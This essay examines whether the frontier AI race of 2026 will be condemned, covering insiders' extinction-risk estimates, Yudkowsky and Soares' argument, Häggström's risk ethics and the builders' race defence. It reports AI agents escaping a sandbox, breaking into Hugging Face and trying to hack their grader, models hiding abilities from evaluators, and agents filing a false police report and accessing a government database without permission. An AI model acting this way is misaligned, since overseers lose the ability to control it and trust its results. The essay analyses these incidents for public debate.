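# Will Later Generations Condemn the Race to Build Frontier AI?

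## The prediction that the AI race will be condemned

Companies are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) first, and so are the United States and China. Some critics of advanced AI, and some of the people who build it, say that later generations may condemn this race. They compare it to leaded gasoline, cigarette marketing and early nuclear testing, which most people now regard as dangers that the responsible companies and governments should have stopped sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, have used leaded gasoline as a precedent. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has named the cigarette makers as an example AI companies must not follow.

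Retrospective condemnation is a later society's judgment that a past practice was wrong, settled enough that schoolbooks state it without argument.

The prediction concerns the decision by a handful of companies to build ever stronger AI systems quickly. Many familiar complaints about AI concern something else, such as chatbots stating falsehoods, data centers pushing up electricity bills, or employers using AI to replace staff. People could share all of these complaints and think the race itself harmless, and even someone who happily uses a chatbot every day could think that no company should be hurrying to build its successor.

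### Frontier AI and the fears about it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which only a few companies can afford to build. General-purpose systems differ from programs that do one job, such as finding tumors on scans. Most are large language models, which developers first train to predict enormous amounts of text and then train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. The newest ones also work as agents that can run code, use websites and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now do most of the programming at major AI companies. The frontier moves with each release, so a system that counted as frontier AI in 2023 no longer does.

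Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, by September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were talking openly about the arrival of AGI. People in the companies worry most about getting from there to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of designing the next generation, which then does that work better still. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that this process had already begun across the industry and had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing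 It Can Still Cause Harm*, argued that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI at all.

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. It arises because developers train a model's behavior instead of writing it line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well, and a model can score well in ways nobody wanted. In one case in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Developers can notice and correct a failure like this in a weak system, but a superintelligent system might be able to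 hide the failure or resist the correction, so researchers want to solve the problem before anyone builds one. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Axios reported.

Extinction risk here means the chance that AI ends all human life. The usual fear is of a system that can outthink people, pursues goals that conflict with theirs and cannot be switched off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) holds that extinction is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon with anything like current methods. Others give lower figures. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX builds frontier models, sees a 10 to 20% chance, according to Garton Ash (2026) in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*,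 while Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, said "My intuition is, we're toast". In May 2023 Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it too, according to Pillay in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*.

These numbers are personal judgments, since there are no past cases to count, and informed people differ widely. They also matter to the prediction because, even if they turn out to be badly wrong, they are a written record of what the builders believed while they were building.

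### The race in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field, and Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX compete with them. Much of the contest is commercial. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described a handful of companies in an "outright race" for market share and investors' cash, with Anthropic winning. Anthropic was preparing to go public and boasting of a possible $30 trillion market. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told Pillay that AI teams had more than once had to skip steps to launch before a competitor.

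The other contest is between countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

This race is unusual in how many of the people taking part say that it is dangerous. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They said they were not simply slowing down themselves because each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" against doing so alone. In September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The same month the labs signed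 a voluntary accord at the White House.

On November 30, 2026, the leading companies again asked for limits, within hours of one another, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Amodei proposed that Congress require independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Hassabis endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed people, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say what the first limit should be or who would check that labs kept to it.

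The companies do not intend to stop in the meantime. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits, also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". As of early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

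People disagree about how far to believe the warnings. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford and small ones cannot. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits while its leaders talk about safety. But the companies have also slowed some of their own work out of caution. Anthropic delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks, and OpenAI says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an agent escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. These delays were modest, but they are hard to explain if the companies' fear is only advertising.

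Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and denied that the fear was a marketing stunt. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced a post in which Coxon wrote that executives tone down their language in the press and "express fear privately". If Coxon is right, the executives' public warnings understate what they believe.

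### Four separate claims

People who predict condemnation usually make several claims at once. A reader can accept some and reject others, so it helps to consider them separately.

One claim is that the race is wrong, whoever takes part in it and whatever anyone later thinks of it. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* makes this claim bluntly in its title. Coxon charged, more specifically, that the companies' safety work is inadequate to the pressure under which people do it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that Coxon had not called that work fake.

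Saying that the race is wrong is different from saying that the people in it deserve blame. Few of us would blame a nurse who gave a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy had mislabeled the bottle, even though it should not have happened. Ignorance excuses people, and sometimes pressure does too. *Pacing the Frontier* in effect describes such pressure. A company that slows down alone may lose its place without making anyone safer. If that is true, any single company is less to blame, even if the race as a whole is indefensible.

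Newspaper columnist Michael Dobie rejects competitive pressure as an excuse. In *AI race needs human judgment and restraint* (2026), he wrote that it takes "a certain moral depravity" to admit that one's actions can harm others and still refuse to stop voluntarily. Individual motives can also undermine an excuse that might otherwise work. Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical AI Moral Judgments Swamped by Competitive Forces* describes a senior employee at an AI start-up who saw a 50% chance that AI would end life as we know it. Asked how they could keep helping to build it, the employee answered, "in the meantime, I get to have a nice house and car."

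The prediction that later generations will condemn the race is a claim about future opinion. It could come true even if the race were justified, since later generations make mistakes too, and it could fail even if the race were wrong, because people might forget about it or like its results. There are also rival forecasts. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in February 2025 that history would see the period as "the beginning of a golden age of innovation". Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, wrote that the catastrophe is not coming and that "the most magical age in human history" is.

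Finally, some people treat the forecast as a reason to change course now, but that takes a further argument. If the race is wrong, its wrongness is already a reason to stop, and it is unclear what a prediction about future opinion adds. The prediction might be evidence that people today are overlooking something their descendants will find obvious. Or it might only motivate executives by making them fear for their reputations.

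### Judging a choice before and after the outcome

Suppose someone drives home drunk and hits nothing. Judged ex ante, by what the driver could have known when setting out, this was clearly a bad choice because it put other people in serious danger. Judged ex post, by what followed from it, the choice did no harm. Conversely, a sober driver who keeps to the speed limit may kill a child who runs into the road, a terrible result even though the driving was faultless. Our ordinary reactions draw on both standards. We disapprove of the drunk driver who gets home safely, but we disapprove far more of one who kills somebody. Philosophers discuss whether that difference makes sense as part of the problem of moral luck.

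Coxon's accusation that the companies are "gambling with our lives" is about the risk they are taking, so it would stand even if the gamble paid off. It is harder to tell whether later generations would judge the companies by the risk or the result, because they will know how things turned out. If AI cures diseases and nobody dies, few of them may care what probabilities researchers were quoting in 2026. The builders could therefore be guilty by Coxon's standard and never face condemnation, or could have acted reasonably and be condemned anyway after a disaster.

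Amodei argues that building AI is not like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the size of the danger depends on how carefully companies train, test and, when necessary, hold back their models. Amodei also wrote that building the technology too fast "is reckless". Amodei and the companies' critics therefore agree that reckless speed would be wrong whatever the outcome, and much of their disagreement is about whether the present speed is reckless.

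There are three main views of the prediction. Critics such as MIRI hold that the race is already reckless, because companies are exposing everyone to a danger they admit they do not yet know how to control. The companies answer that a careful developer does more good inside the race than outside it, since others would carry on regardless and the benefits of AI are too great to give up. Optimists about AI, and people who doubt that superintelligence is coming, expect later generations to blame those who caused delay or to forget the alarm altogether.

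## The case that the race is already reckless

Taking a risk can be wrong even if no harm results, as when a drunk driver gets home safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström judge the AI race by that standard. The race is already reckless if, as they argue, building ever stronger AI could kill everyone, and the people building it know this and have no adequate plan to prevent it.

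### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worst

Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. Their argument begins with the claim that modern AI is "grown" rather than "crafted". Engineers understand the training procedure, but they cannot look inside the finished system and find out what its goals are.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food and had many children, and it produced people who enjoy sweetness and sex. Those people then invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. In the same way, they argue, an AI trained to be helpful may end up pursuing something only loosely related to helpfulness, and nobody may notice until the system is powerful enough to act on it. Even without hating people, such a system would have reasons to take resources they need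 and to stop anyone from switching it off, and if it could far outthink them, it would probably succeed.

The last step in the argument is that humanity gets only one try at superintelligence. Engineers usually learn from accidents. After the Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier died in an engine explosion in 1930, his apprentice developed better precautions. Yudkowsky and Soares tell this story in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the companion website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. With superintelligence, they write, there would be "no one left behind this time to learn and try again".

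Many researchers disagree with this step. If AI improves gradually, weaker systems should fail first, in ways people can survive and learn from. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, long expected gradual progress that people could make safe. But Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Others reject the whole argument. According to *ASI existential risk*, Turing Award winner Yann LeCun has called discussion of extinction "premature" and "preposterous".

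Yudkowsky and Soares also have to explain why intelligent people would build something that could kill the builders too. They answer partly with the example of Thomas Midgley, the American engineer who put lead into gasoline, insisted that it was safe, and gave himself lead poisoning. They admit that the comparison is imperfect. Midgley was deluded about the danger, whereas several heads of AI companies openly acknowledge it. Those leaders cannot plead ignorance, as Midgley perhaps could, but they have given the public a warning that he did not.

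### The builders' own odds

Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is far more likely than not. A reader can reject that estimate and still conclude that the race is reckless, using only the lower estimates from people in the industry.

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10 to 25% | Something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" |
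| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| A former head of OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team | Between 10 and 90% | A catastrophe as serious as human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | More than 10% | AI killing all humans within the next decade |

These people are estimating different things. Amodei's figure includes disasters that many people would survive. The philosopher Émile Torres wrongly reports it as a 25% chance of killing everyone in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*. Hubinger's figure is for killing everyone, but it concerns future systems. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported that Hubinger considers the current risk low. Samuel Marks, who also works on safety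 at Anthropic, said that concern tends to rise with seniority, Axios reported.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare such numbers with the standards of bridge engineers, who generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Amodei's lower figure, 10%, is ten thousand times that limit, and the loss would be far greater. Yudkowsky and Soares write that governments would immediately close a bridge if engineers forecast a 10 to 25% chance that it would kill even one person. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) made a similar comparison, to Boeing's head of safety telling an airline passenger that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

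Yudkowsky and Soares use anesthesia to explain how an industry could get used to such odds. For more than two decades from the 1950s, anesthesia killed between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients. Anesthetists thought this rate was low because surgery itself killed more people. In the 1980s they adopted a simple set of monitoring standards and cut deaths about a hundredfold. AI researchers who casually swap estimates of doom may likewise have stopped noticing how strange their numbers are.

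The bridge comparison has a weakness, though. We demand very safe bridges partly because engineers know how to build them and travelers can usually wait or go another way. But a surgeon may reasonably operate with a 10% risk of killing a patient who would otherwise die. How much risk is tolerable depends on what happens if nobody takes it, and the companies say that stopping would also be dangerous.

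Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It. Even at Amodei's odds, they argue, the companies should be looking for an alternative to giving up or charging ahead, and a company that feels forced to race should be begging world leaders to end the race. They complained that Amodei had instead told Congress that AI models were similar to cars or airplanes, useful machines that could be lethal if badly designed. This criticism is now partly out of date, because Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have all since asked for limits, though they have also kept building.

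### The taxi and the rising bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, starts from a much smaller risk. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. You would of course say no if the driver offered to jump the gap to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

Häggström then puts Sam Altman in the taxi driver's position, deciding in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5. Both decisions weigh a smaller gain against a terrible loss, but they differ in several ways. The taxi passenger knows the odds, while nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. The model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it could also kill eight billion people instead of four. And the taxi driver at least asks the passenger's permission. Häggström thinks each of these differences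 gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

This is easy to accept where the odds are unknown and nobody has asked permission. The difference in stakes is harder to accept, because the possible good grows along with the possible harm. Saving five minutes is worth almost nothing next to a life, but a cure for cancer would save millions of lives. The taxi story does not show how much risk such benefits would justify, so Häggström then asks how small the risk would have to be.

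It cannot be zero. Crossing a street carries some minute chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in a global disaster, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. If GPT-5 had one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> of ending civilization, nobody should care. But suppose the chance were one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths, meaning the average toll if people could take the same gamble many times over, would be

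8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000.

Häggström calls that "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

Häggström does not treat this sum as decisive. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss runs into the same problem as Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of eternal reward should outweigh every earthly concern. If the imagined loss is large enough, the same reasoning could rule out almost anything, including crossing the street. Counting future generations makes the problem worse. If 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future, the expected toll of a one-in-a-million risk rises from 8,000 to 10 billion. Häggström has some sympathy with counting this way but calls it an impractical detour, since AI may threaten people alive now.

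None of this helps the companies much at the odds in the table above, because someone who distrusts expected values when the chance is one in a million can still rely on them when it is one in ten. Ten percent of eight billion people is 800 million.

### Aaronson's Faust parameter

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of human extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. The name refers to the scholar of legend who bargained with the devil for knowledge, and Aaronson set his own parameter at 2%. He would not consider a lower risk reason enough to halt, because humanity faces many other threats to its survival and AI might save us from some of them.

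Aaronson has also estimated the actual risk at about 2%, which is a separate judgment from how much risk is acceptable. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson explained half-jokingly that this was the geometric mean of the 50% that some friends considered sane and the 0.1% that the rest did. The estimate covered only the classic scenario of a runaway machine with an alien goal, and Aaronson put the chance of a catastrophe in which AI plays some part much higher. Later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson credited Yudkowsky and Soares with having seen further ahead and wrote that "the least I can do is update". Someone whose estimate and tolerance are both near 2% would need to raise the estimate only slightly to conclude that development should stop.

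Häggström does not give a Faust parameter but says that it is far below the present risk, which Häggström puts in the double digits.

### How a small risk adds up

Häggström also warns against applying a Faust parameter to one release at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would seem to be acceptable for GPT-6 too, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Suppose that every release carries a 2% chance of disaster, independent of the others. The chance of getting through one release safely is 0.98, and the chance of getting through *n* of them is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that disaster has struck by then is therefore

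1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>.

After 10 releases this comes to 18%. It passes 50% at the 35th release and reaches 87% after 100. The leading companies together could make 35 releases in a few years.

The risks may not be independent, however. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the industry's methods are fundamentally unsafe, in which case each release has an even chance of causing disaster, and a 96% chance that the methods are sound and no release ever will. The first release still carries a 2% risk, but the total risk can never exceed 4%, however many models the companies release. Each safe release is also evidence that the methods are sound. After one, the chance that they are unsafe falls to about 2%, and the risk from the next release to about 1%.

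The truth is probably between these two cases. Successive models share training methods, and companies copy one another, so if one model is safe, another of about the same strength probably is too. The total risk from 35 releases is therefore lower than the simple sum of their individual risks.

But the models are getting stronger. Häggström argues that AI has caused no society-scale disaster so far mostly because no model has been capable enough to fully strain the companies' safety tests. If so, we can learn little from a long run of safe releases about the first model that could escape control. Yudkowsky and Soares would put nearly all of the danger in that first model, so on their view the number of releases hardly matters.

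The calculation is a poor forecast, but Häggström is right to warn that a limit on the risk of each release does not limit the total. To keep the total risk from 35 independent releases down to 2%, each could carry a risk of no more than about 0.06%, or roughly one in 1,700. Aaronson meant the 2% to cover AI development as a whole, so all the companies together would have to stay within it.

### Asking everyone's permission

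Most of us can accept a risk for ourselves that nobody else may impose on us. Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate, and it seems natural to say that Altman needs ours before risking our lives. Häggström finds this principle hard to apply. If every person on Earth had a veto, one refusal could stop any project that affects everyone, and much technological progress would have been impossible. If a majority could decide, the minority would bear the risk without agreeing to it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that a majority's decision should not count as informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out.

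Häggström therefore drops the medical model and asks for collective consent. That would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and Häggström wrote in August 2025 that nothing like this existed. Torres makes the complaint more angrily, recalling that Altman said in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let much of the world elect representatives to a governance board, which it never did. Torres adds that the public would probably vote to end the enterprise, citing a 2026 Pew study in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned.

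The poll is weak evidence that the public wants to ban the next model. People can worry about AI in daily life without wanting a ban, and people who dislike a technology often go on using it. But the companies cannot claim consent from the poll either. The more than a billion people who use chatbots have not agreed to a chance of extinction by doing so, and people who never use them bear the same risk.

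### Are the numbers only guesses?

Much of this argument depends on the insiders' estimates, which are only personal judgments. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) calls publishing them "wildly irresponsible". Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, points out that epidemiologists in the COVID-19 pandemic could study populations, earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms, while people who estimate the chance of extinction from AI have nothing comparable. The public hears "10%" from a head of alignment science and takes it for an expert measurement. Gold agrees that AI poses serious risks but thinks people can warn about them without inventing a number.

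Axios noted that inside a lab, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. If a bridge's builders told us they could only guess whether it would stand, learning that the guess was poor would not make us feel safer.

Häggström's reply is that the developers carry the burden of proof. Critics do not have to show that the danger is large. Before releasing a model, its developers should have to show convincingly that the danger is small, and Häggström says they have "utterly failed" to do so. Their main evidence comes from evals, tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make weapons. Häggström gives several reasons why passing them proves little:

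- Testers can try only a finite number of situations, and users of GPT-4 kept finding new abilities in it for months after its release.
- A model that is capable enough may hide its abilities from the testers. Ruling this out requires trusting the very results that are in doubt.
- The testers have to run a model before they can know whether running it is safe.

The last of these seems less abstract now than it did in 2025. OpenAI's agents broke out in July 2026, and the nonprofits now suing the company say it did not find out until days later.

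An imagined catastrophe isn't enough to put the burden of proof on developers, or nobody could ever release anything new. LeCun, who considers the danger absurd, could fairly ask for evidence before accepting any burden. Amodei and Hubinger are in a different position, because they say the danger is real. The law generally calls people reckless if they knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk. What Amodei and Hubinger believe therefore matters even if they turn out to be mistaken, just as firing into a house you think is occupied is terrible even if the family is away.

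This is why a skeptic about superintelligence can join the condemnation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport, who doubts that the companies can build superintelligence, found what Hubinger and Marks wrote more shocking than the resignation that prompted it.

The companies can still argue that their risk is not "unjustified," because a person who knowingly takes a grave risk to prevent a graver one may not be reckless. Whether the companies are doing that is a separate question.

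### Blaming the people who build it

Geoffrey Miller, an American evolutionary psychologist, thinks that critics of the race have been too polite. In an online discussion shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, he urged them to stigmatize the people who lead, fund, staff and defend the industry, and to call them evil. He argued that people pass moral judgment on other people far more readily than on abstract forces such as competition. In his view, parents who believed that somebody was endangering their children would denounce that person, so critics who warn of extinction while staying friendly with AI researchers seem insincere. Miller would also stigmatize safety staff at the companies, though he thinks those who left and exposed what they had seen could redeem themselves.

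Others in the discussion agreed that the work was terrible but objected to condemning the workers. They argued that calling someone evil makes it harder for that person to change sides gradually, and is a grave wrong if the accuser is mistaken. An alignment researcher at OpenAI replied that they worked there because they took the risk seriously, and that comparisons with Nazis, which some participants had made, did not encourage them to keep talking.

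Yudkowsky and Soares's account is hard to reconcile with Miller's. They say that AI is unusual because of the consequences of failure, and that the people in charge are not especially reckless. In their view, ordinary ambition, optimism and the habit of following orders are enough to explain what is happening. They also suspect that many executives do not quite believe their own warnings, and that some say AI might end the world partly because it sounds visionary. If so, those executives are less like the man who fires into an occupied house than like someone who fires without thinking about whether anyone is home. They would still deserve blame, but of a different kind.

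Häggström offers four explanations for the companies' behavior: the belief that someone else would do it anyway, each company's conviction that it should get there first, overconfidence about solving alignment, and commercial pressure. Häggström adds that explaining a behavior does not excuse it.

### The lawsuit in California

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, citing the companies' own statements. The four nonprofits asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and allege that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to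 public health or to people's use of their property, including their computer systems. They also say the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other work.

Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), written for nonprofits, quotes one executive after another on the dangers of AI. The lawyers write of the defendants' warnings in general, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". The lawyers also quote a filing that Anthropic made the same week as the complaint, to prepare for selling shares. In it, Anthropic said that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry can cover.

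Those quotations are good evidence that the companies knew of a danger, but they do not show how large it is. For that, the lawyers cite past incidents, including an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police and another agent's unauthorized access to an Australian government health database. These harms are real but small, and far from extinction. If the suit leads courts to punish companies for admitting danger, executives may learn to keep quiet about it.

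States have asked for narrower orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight other states sued in October to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. That condition would put the burden of proof on OpenAI, where Häggström says it belongs.

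## The builders' case for staying in the race

In November 2025 Dario Amodei told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that AI companies could end up like the cigarette or opioid companies, which knew of dangers and did not talk about them. Cigarette makers publicly disputed the link between smoking and cancer after their own scientists had found evidence for it. On this view, people condemn those companies for silence and carelessness, so a company that builds something dangerous might escape the same judgment by speaking openly about the danger and working hard to reduce it. In September 2026 Amodei accused the AI industry of failing even to speak openly, saying "For too long the industry lied" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

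Openness alone does not justify building frontier AI. A cigarette company that had published everything it knew would have behaved much better than the real ones did, but few people would now praise it for continuing to sell cigarettes. The builders also have to show that somebody should be building frontier AI and that they are the right people to do it.

The builders justify their work partly by the good that AI could do. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. These benefits are a reason to want the technology eventually, but the builders rely on the race defence to explain why a company that fears it should build it now, in competition with others.

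### The race defence

The race defence says that stopping alone is pointless or harmful because someone less careful will go ahead. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, gives a full version. If one company does not build powerful AI, he argues, others will do so almost as quickly, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. As an argument, it has three premises:

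- Somebody will build the technology whatever any one company does.
- A careful company at the front makes the result better.
- Leaving would not slow the others down.

The builders argue that everyone is safer if a careful company takes part in the race. This is a better defence than a bicycle thief's claim that someone else would have stolen the unlocked bike anyway, which does not excuse the theft.

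Some invented numbers show what that requires. Suppose that, without the careful company, the others would build superintelligence with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the careful company joins, it has one chance in four of getting there first, and its own system would carry a risk of only 10%. If nothing else changes, the total risk falls to

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5%.

But a strong new competitor may make the others hurry. If their risk rises from 20% to 24%, the total becomes

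0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 24% = 20.5%,

and the careful company has made things worse by joining. In this example, it does more harm than good once it raises the others' risk by more than about 3.3 percentage points. If its example makes the others more careful, on the other hand, the total drops below 17.5%. Much of the dispute between the builders and their critics is about what a careful company does to its rivals.

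Even if the calculation comes out in the company's favor, it shows only that staying is better than leaving. A 17.5% chance of catastrophe would still be appalling, and a government that could stop all the companies at once would have a better option than either of the company's.

### Would someone else build it anyway?

To support this premise, the builders need evidence that rivals are close behind and that no government would stop them. Several American companies compete at the frontier. In early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, Amodei described DeepSeek as the first Chinese company able to "go toe to toe" with them (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He also thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that somebody was probably bound to find it once the transistor existed.

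But the recipe needs enormous numbers of advanced chips. Amodei himself wants democracies to deny authoritarian states chips and chipmaking machines in order to slow them by a few years, and he writes that such export controls "appear to mostly just work". If so, governments can slow AI by controlling chips, and they mainly lack the will to do it at home. He partly concedes this when he calls the money to be made from AI a "trap" that makes even simple restraints hard to pass.

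The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei narrows the range of actions under discussion and attacks people who speak too plainly. The complaint has some force, because executives whom governments consult make AI harder to stop if they keep saying that nobody can stop it.

Amodei's view of what is possible has shifted. In January he called stopping, or even substantially slowing, the technology "fundamentally untenable". In September he wrote, "We must slow the pace". He pointed to AI's growing role in building its successors and to the Hugging Face break-in, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. These are reasons to think slowing down has become more urgent, but they do not make it easier. The January essay did, however, leave room for "a slight moderation", and the September plan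 would let companies keep training new models.

### The race to the top

Fortune (2025) explained Amodei's phrase "race to the bottom" as companies competing to release products as fast as possible without minding the risks. Amodei wants Anthropic to start a "race to the top", in which companies also compete on safety. If this works, a careful company does good even if a rival reaches superintelligence first. To support this argument, the builders need evidence that rivals copy the careful company, that the practices they copy reduce the danger, and that the company keeps its own rules when they become expensive.

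Their best example is the responsible scaling policy, which Anthropic was the first to publish. It sorts models into safety levels, based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and requires stricter protection at each one. A model reaches the third level if it could let an unskilled person do things with biological, chemical or radiological weapons that would otherwise take something like a PhD in virology. Amodei told the CFR audience that such a model, left unguarded, could raise the number of people able to do this from tens of thousands to tens of millions. Anthropic therefore has to protect the model from theft and train it to refuse such requests. Amodei said the other companies had all published their own policies within months.

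So the companies do copy one another, but it is harder to show that this has made anyone safer, since OpenAI's agents still escaped in July 2026.

Anthropic has also changed its safety commitments. Amodei said in early 2025 that they had held up, "so far, fingers crossed", but the company has since amended a core safety principle as competition grew. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Amodei thinks such rules in general easily become too rigid, because lines that seem important in advance can look silly later. That is believable in a field moving this fast, but outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat when the company that wrote the rule also decides when to change it.

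People inside Anthropic feel the pressure too. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned in February 2026, wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026). The same week, Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder to bear. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public is unlikely to reduce that pressure. d’Ancona (2026) argues in *Inside the cult of Anthropic* that the sale and the breakneck pace of the technology bring closer the disaster Anthropic warns about.

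### Would leaving slow the others?

The builders have one suggestive case. In 2022 Anthropic held back the first version of its chatbot, Claude, for roughly six months. Amodei told the CFR audience that the company was unsure the model was safe and did not want to "kick off a race". OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race started without Anthropic. The delay did not stop other companies, and Amodei thinks it had "real commercial consequences" for Anthropic.

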